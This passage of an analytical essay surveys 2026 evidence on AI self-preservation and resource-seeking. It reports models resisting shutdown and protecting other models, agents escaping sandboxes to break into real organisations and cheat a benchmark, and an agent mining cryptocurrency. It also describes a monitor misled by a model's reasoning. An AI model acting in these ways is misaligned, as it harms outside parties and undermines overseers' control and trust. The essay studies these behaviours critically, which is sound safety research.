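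Fortune (2026) reported in April on a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who gave seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reproduced the behaviour in two coding tools, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Carlsmith's point about protecting agents with similar objectives doesn't explain the behaviour well, because protecting the other model got in the way of the assigned task. Imitation, or a learned concern for other AI systems, seems more likely.

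*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to isolate a model's concern for its own survival. The researchers give a model the same decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. A model that thinks upgrades are risky should give the same advice in both roles. If it exaggerates the risks only when it faces replacement, its advice depends on its own position. But the design doesn't exclude role-play, since a model could argue for whichever side it is assigned without caring about either.

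There is direct evidence that training text can produce self-preserving behaviour even when the task doesn't call for it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 new scenarios. In one, a model on a university help desk was asked to write a short note about an incident during an account migration. Although the user repeatedly asked for the note and not a pitch, the model recommended keeping itself available until the migration was over. A judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. The result shows that the behaviour can spread to situations unrelated to the training text, but it doesn't show that ordinary training contains enough of this text to cause it.

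### Shortcuts that are necessary, useful or pointless

The most direct test of the link between means and ends came in May 2026. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten models seven computing tasks that a remote office assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team or overriding the controls that would shut down the machine. The researchers varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut and whether it was useful, with 210 runs for each condition.

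| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful but not necessary | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, necessary because the official route is blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden and useful, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Forbidden and useful, with critical stakes and existential framing | 1.4% |

The models took the shortcut about nine times as often when they couldn't complete the task without it. When the rules allowed a shortcut that didn't help with the task, they mostly ignored it, as a sensible doctor would ignore Drug 2. More dramatic language made almost no difference, which is evidence against imitation of stories as the main explanation in these tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read the records of the 86 runs with a shortcut and judged that in 83 of them the model took it to try to complete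 the task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first.

These results support the idea that usefulness and necessity influence what models do. They give much less support to the idea that these reasons usually determine what models do, because models refused or failed to take the necessary shortcut in more than four out of five runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases in which a model took the shortcut, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In one task where the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 covered a 500-credit shortfall by taking credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

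Blocking the official route makes the shortcut necessary, but repeated failures might also lead a model to try whatever tool is left or conclude that the rules don't fit the situation. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Giving them an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, as did reminding them of the policy. Reporting the problem didn't complete the task, but it gave the models a legitimate way to respond.

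Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for the opposite case, in which a model acquires resources or protects itself although its task doesn't require it. They had seven models administer a Linux computer, on tasks where extra power would offer some advantage. An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. Before the human review, the average scores were 0.87% for acquiring resources and 0.34% for self-preservation. After it, the rate of power-seeking of any kind ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes began tasks that nobody had assigned, apparently because it misread the task list.

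In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. The overall rate of flagged behaviour was 1% with this warning alone and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. It went back to fix earlier failures and said openly that it wanted to stay above the threshold. This is self-preservation in a sense, but it is also how most employers hope someone will respond to a warning about poor work.

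The low rates are good evidence that these models have no general tendency to seek resources, at least in tasks this short. They are weak evidence of what a model would do if it needed more than it had, because the test counts only actions beyond what the task requires. Flagged behaviour was more common in longer tasks, occurring in 8.7% of those that lasted 16 to 20 turns and 1% of those that lasted five or fewer. This may be because models that are stuck look for other ways to succeed, but a longer task also gives a model more chances to do something that a judge will flag.

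Azarm and colleagues found much more resistance when a message told a model to abandon its work. Even though the message carried the correct security code, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it in 60% to 70% of runs and GPT-5.2 in about 40%. Both models questioned whether the message was genuine, and Opus suggested that an attacker had copied the code. From the outside, this looks the same as a model persisting in its task, but some of the caution may be what developers want. An assistant that abandoned its work whenever a stranger sent the right words would be easy to sabotage.

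### What models write about instrumental goals

Yufei He and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test, InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, making copies of oneself, hacking, deception and similar strategies. A second model judges whether each answer proposes or endorses the strategy. The test covers more convergent goals than the maths problems do, but it measures only a model's written answers, not its actions.

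The scores depend heavily on wording. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short passage to the end of each scenario given to Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model gave instrumental answers 82% of the time when the passage encouraged it to protect its ability to act, and 3% of the time when the passage required transparency and acceptance of overrides. The encouraging passage comes close to asking for the behaviour, so the 82% reflects what the model will do on request more than what it tends to do.

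In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same scenarios to test whether training a model to succeed at tasks teaches it to value survival and resources. If it does, the model's score should rise as training continues. They tracked the score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding.

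| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

The score rose and then fell below where it started. The peak is the least certain result, because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that stage, compared with 88% at the end. Even so, the results don't fit the simple view that more training for success means more instrumental reasoning. However, more resources or a longer life would rarely help a model solve a maths problem, so this kind of training is a weak test of Turner and other critics' worry about training on long projects in the world.

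### How far the results generalise

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. He doesn't expect opponents of the empirical argument to deny that some future models will too, unless developers intervene. But he doubts that this is much evidence about whether future systems would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all concerning the maths test.

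His first reason is that carrying on with maths problems harms nobody. A model that cares at all about people would have a far stronger reason to stop if carrying on were disastrous, so resistance might be much rarer. In the blackmail scenario, most models committed a serious wrong, but the victim was fictional and the models may have known that. Neither result is a good basis for estimating what a system would do if it believed lives depended on its stopping.

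Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. This is less of a problem now that there is plenty of evidence from other tasks. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a demonstration with a physical robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Other groups have tested very different tasks. But the rates vary from around 90% in the maths test to around 2% for forbidden shortcuts in ordinary office work, so the reason for caution is now that there is no single rate to generalise from.

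He also points out that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. That is true of the runs with an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and these three were the most capable models in the study. A single outlier is weak evidence about AI systems in general, but someone worried about the least careful developer will want to know how the worst model behaves.

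Thorstad's remaining reason is the DeepMind result, in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. This is his best point, and it undermines any claim that the models had a strong drive to survive. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda wrote their successful instructions after watching earlier ones fail and reading the model's reasoning, whereas people who deploy a system usually have to write its instructions before they see it fail. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also did not test Grok 4. They did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they saw the original behaviour as a warning about accidents caused by ambiguous instructions.

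In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and the reviewers suspect that their sample over-represents influential studies with striking results.

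### Newer models and suspicion of tests

The models in the maths and blackmail tests are more than a year old, and later results suggest that developers can greatly change this behaviour. Anthropic has tested recent Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a model is supposed to stay in. The models could not complete most of the tasks without leaving it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

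These figures concern step 4, though not survival. Leaving the sandbox was usually necessary for the assigned task, but over three versions the models became much less likely to leave, even though the latest is also the most capable at cybersecurity work. Evidently, as training changes, other considerations can more often outweigh the reason to take a necessary means, even when the task and the means stay the same.

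The improvement might be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. By comparison, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

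A model that thinks someone is grading its obedience may accept a shutdown that it would otherwise resist. But Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted because it thought that getting past the shutdown notice was the real test. Experiments could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often models resist a shutdown that they believe is real.

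## Unplanned conduct on real systems

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test of their obedience, so it helps to look at their behaviour when nobody has set up such a test. In 2026, developers reported several cases in which a model took an unauthorised step towards completing an assigned task. Many of these happened during evaluations of technical skill that accidentally affected real systems outside the exercise.

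### Four exercises that reached the internet

The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

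| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model did | What it acquired or tried to acquire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that needed the public internet | Uploaded harmful software to a public repository | An email account, a phone number, money, login credentials |
| An internal research model | The practice machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Access and files |
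| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | User records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own access to the practice machine | Broke into an outsider's machine | Administrator access, further credentials |

Nothing in these exercises depended on the model's own survival, but resources did matter, most clearly for Mythos 5. To upload its software, it needed an account, which required an email address, and it tried to get a phone number to register one. It looked for money to pay for the number by trying payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and uploaded the software.

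Mythos 5 was looking for a hidden piece of text and ended up trying to get money, which is the kind of reasoning Bostrom described. But it apparently sought only enough to pay for a phone number, and it did without the money once a free service was enough. Sharadin would expect this of an agent with a goal it can complete, so the case is little evidence about agents with open-ended goals.

### How the reasons against gave way

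The prompts described the exercise as cut off from the internet but didn't say which systems were off limits. The models still had some reason to hold back. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the software to the real repository would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet around it was probably simulated, and carried on.

Mythos 5 adopted a view of the facts on which it had no reason against attacking outsiders, so its reason to find the flag did not have to outweigh one. Someone who learns that a better college policy requires killing the old don can give up the policy, but Mythos 5 kept its goal of finding the flag and changed its view of the means instead.

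It had poor grounds for doing so. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and describes the willingness to keep pursuing a task despite the risk of harm as recklessness.

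Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with small changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say that it might be, but had no clear effect on what it did. Telling the model outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated place to upload the software. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model at once in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since.

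If Mythos 5 had been weighing the reason not to attack outsiders against the value of the flag, a delay of three turns shouldn't have mattered, because the reason was just as good afterwards. The result fits better with a habit of persistence, since a few turns of the model's own activity were often enough to override an instruction.

Opus 4.7 behaved more like an agent weighing reasons, in that it pursued the flag until it had a clear reason to leave the company alone and then usually did so. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged permission. It took some action against the company's site in 69% of replays, and in almost as many (67%) when it saw evidence that the company was a long-established business. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading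 pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

### Models that tried to stop

The early version of Opus 4.6 realised that it had made its exercise impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it searched for the flag on machines unrelated to the exercise.

The internal research model had no such command. When Anthropic replayed the model's run with the command added and promised no penalty for using it, the model always quit within four turns of finding that its practice machine was gone. When the replays started later, at a point where the model had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of them.

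When a model working on a single exercise ends the exercise, it also ends its own run, so these results count against a standing desire to keep running. They are consistent with instrumental convergence, because continuing to run can't help with an impossible task. It is harder to explain why the models carried on when they couldn't leave. The lack of an exit partly explains their conduct but doesn't excuse it, because they could have done nothing and waited.

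Training may explain more of the conduct. Anthropic had built training exercises in which the model faced a genuine obstacle and earned a reward only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, so developers evidently have a commercial motive to train models to persist. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's conduct.

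### A thousand agents and one benchmark

In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had worked together through a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which aimed to get the evaluation's answers.

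Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, rejected the idea that the system had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that it did so by cheating. He seems right that it was pursuing the goal it was given. The agents sought internet access and other agents' help, which both count as resources on a broad reading, for the sake of a score.

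Arguments about a single coffee robot leave out the effect of having many agents. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, only for others to continue in their place. So a reason against the attack could stop one agent without changing the outcome. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one would is about 70%. The real agents were not independent, since OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes. Their adopting each other's goals also makes it harder to say that every agent was only doing its assigned task.

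### Workarounds and mistakes

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, some from its own everyday use of Claude. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation. Another got round a fee to reach public data. Several used link-shortening services to avoid a limit on their tool for fetching web pages.

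In the first two cases, the models took modest resources, namely someone else's computing and data, without paying for them. They needed these resources or found them useful for the task they were doing, and survival played no part in either case.

Other cases in the report were probably mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic thinks it was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The tip could have done harm, but it served no further goal, so it is not evidence about how agents choose means.

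### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The reported case that looks most like unprompted resource acquisition comes from an Alibaba-affiliated team training an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) recounts how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder. But the alerts recurred, and when the researchers checked the training records, they found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted computing power from training to mining and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine.

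Any list of convergent goals includes money and computing power, and the paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects". The word "instrumental" is doubtful, because the paper also says that the tasks neither asked for these actions nor required them. If ROME's mining didn't help with the task, the reason to complete the task can't have passed to the mining, even on the most liberal transmission principle. Mythos 5 searched for money as part of a plan, but no one has identified a plan that ROME's mining served.

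The agent might have had some other goal that money would serve. It might also have been reproducing a pattern from its training text, which could easily include accounts of hijacked servers, or trying actions more or less at random, as systems do during reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report how often the mining occurred or quote any reasoning that would help decide between these explanations. The case shows that an agent can acquire resources without being told to, but it is weaker evidence for Bostrom's explanation than the smaller sums that Mythos 5 sought.

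### Rates, motives and selection

Finding a flag is as harmless a goal as fetching coffee, yet models pursuing it broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases of goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to conceal anything. So a system can cross an important limit without wanting power or caring about its own survival, and one well-documented incident is enough to show this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

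Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in July, or about one in 23,500. The rate was much higher in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its scope, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The rate in the reviewed runs is low partly because most of them never put the model in such a position. The simulated rates are probably too high, as Anthropic says, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Neither set of figures measures the rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often models are given a task they can complete only by unauthorised means.

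The models' motives are also hard to establish. When Anthropic first reported the incidents in July, it said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when told that its answer was a private note. Tools for reading the model's internal states found some signs of unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

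The public also sees only some of the incidents. Companies choose what to search for and how much to publish. Anthropic withheld names and details from its October report, partly at the affected organisations' request. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government has begun requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, though these notices need not reach the public. Companies discover some incidents late. Anthropic found the false police tip more than two months after Claude sent it, and OpenAI missed several chances to notice its agents' message board.

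A model's reasoning can also help to hide an incident. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

Selection also biases the reports in the other direction. A model that stops when it meets an obstacle doesn't produce an incident, so the reports contain few cases where the reasons against an action prevailed. If the early Opus 4.6's first attempt to quit had worked, nobody would have written about the episode.

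After July, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as the four. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This limitation matters most for claims about self-preservation, because the search would have missed a model that resisted being switched off inside its own sandbox.
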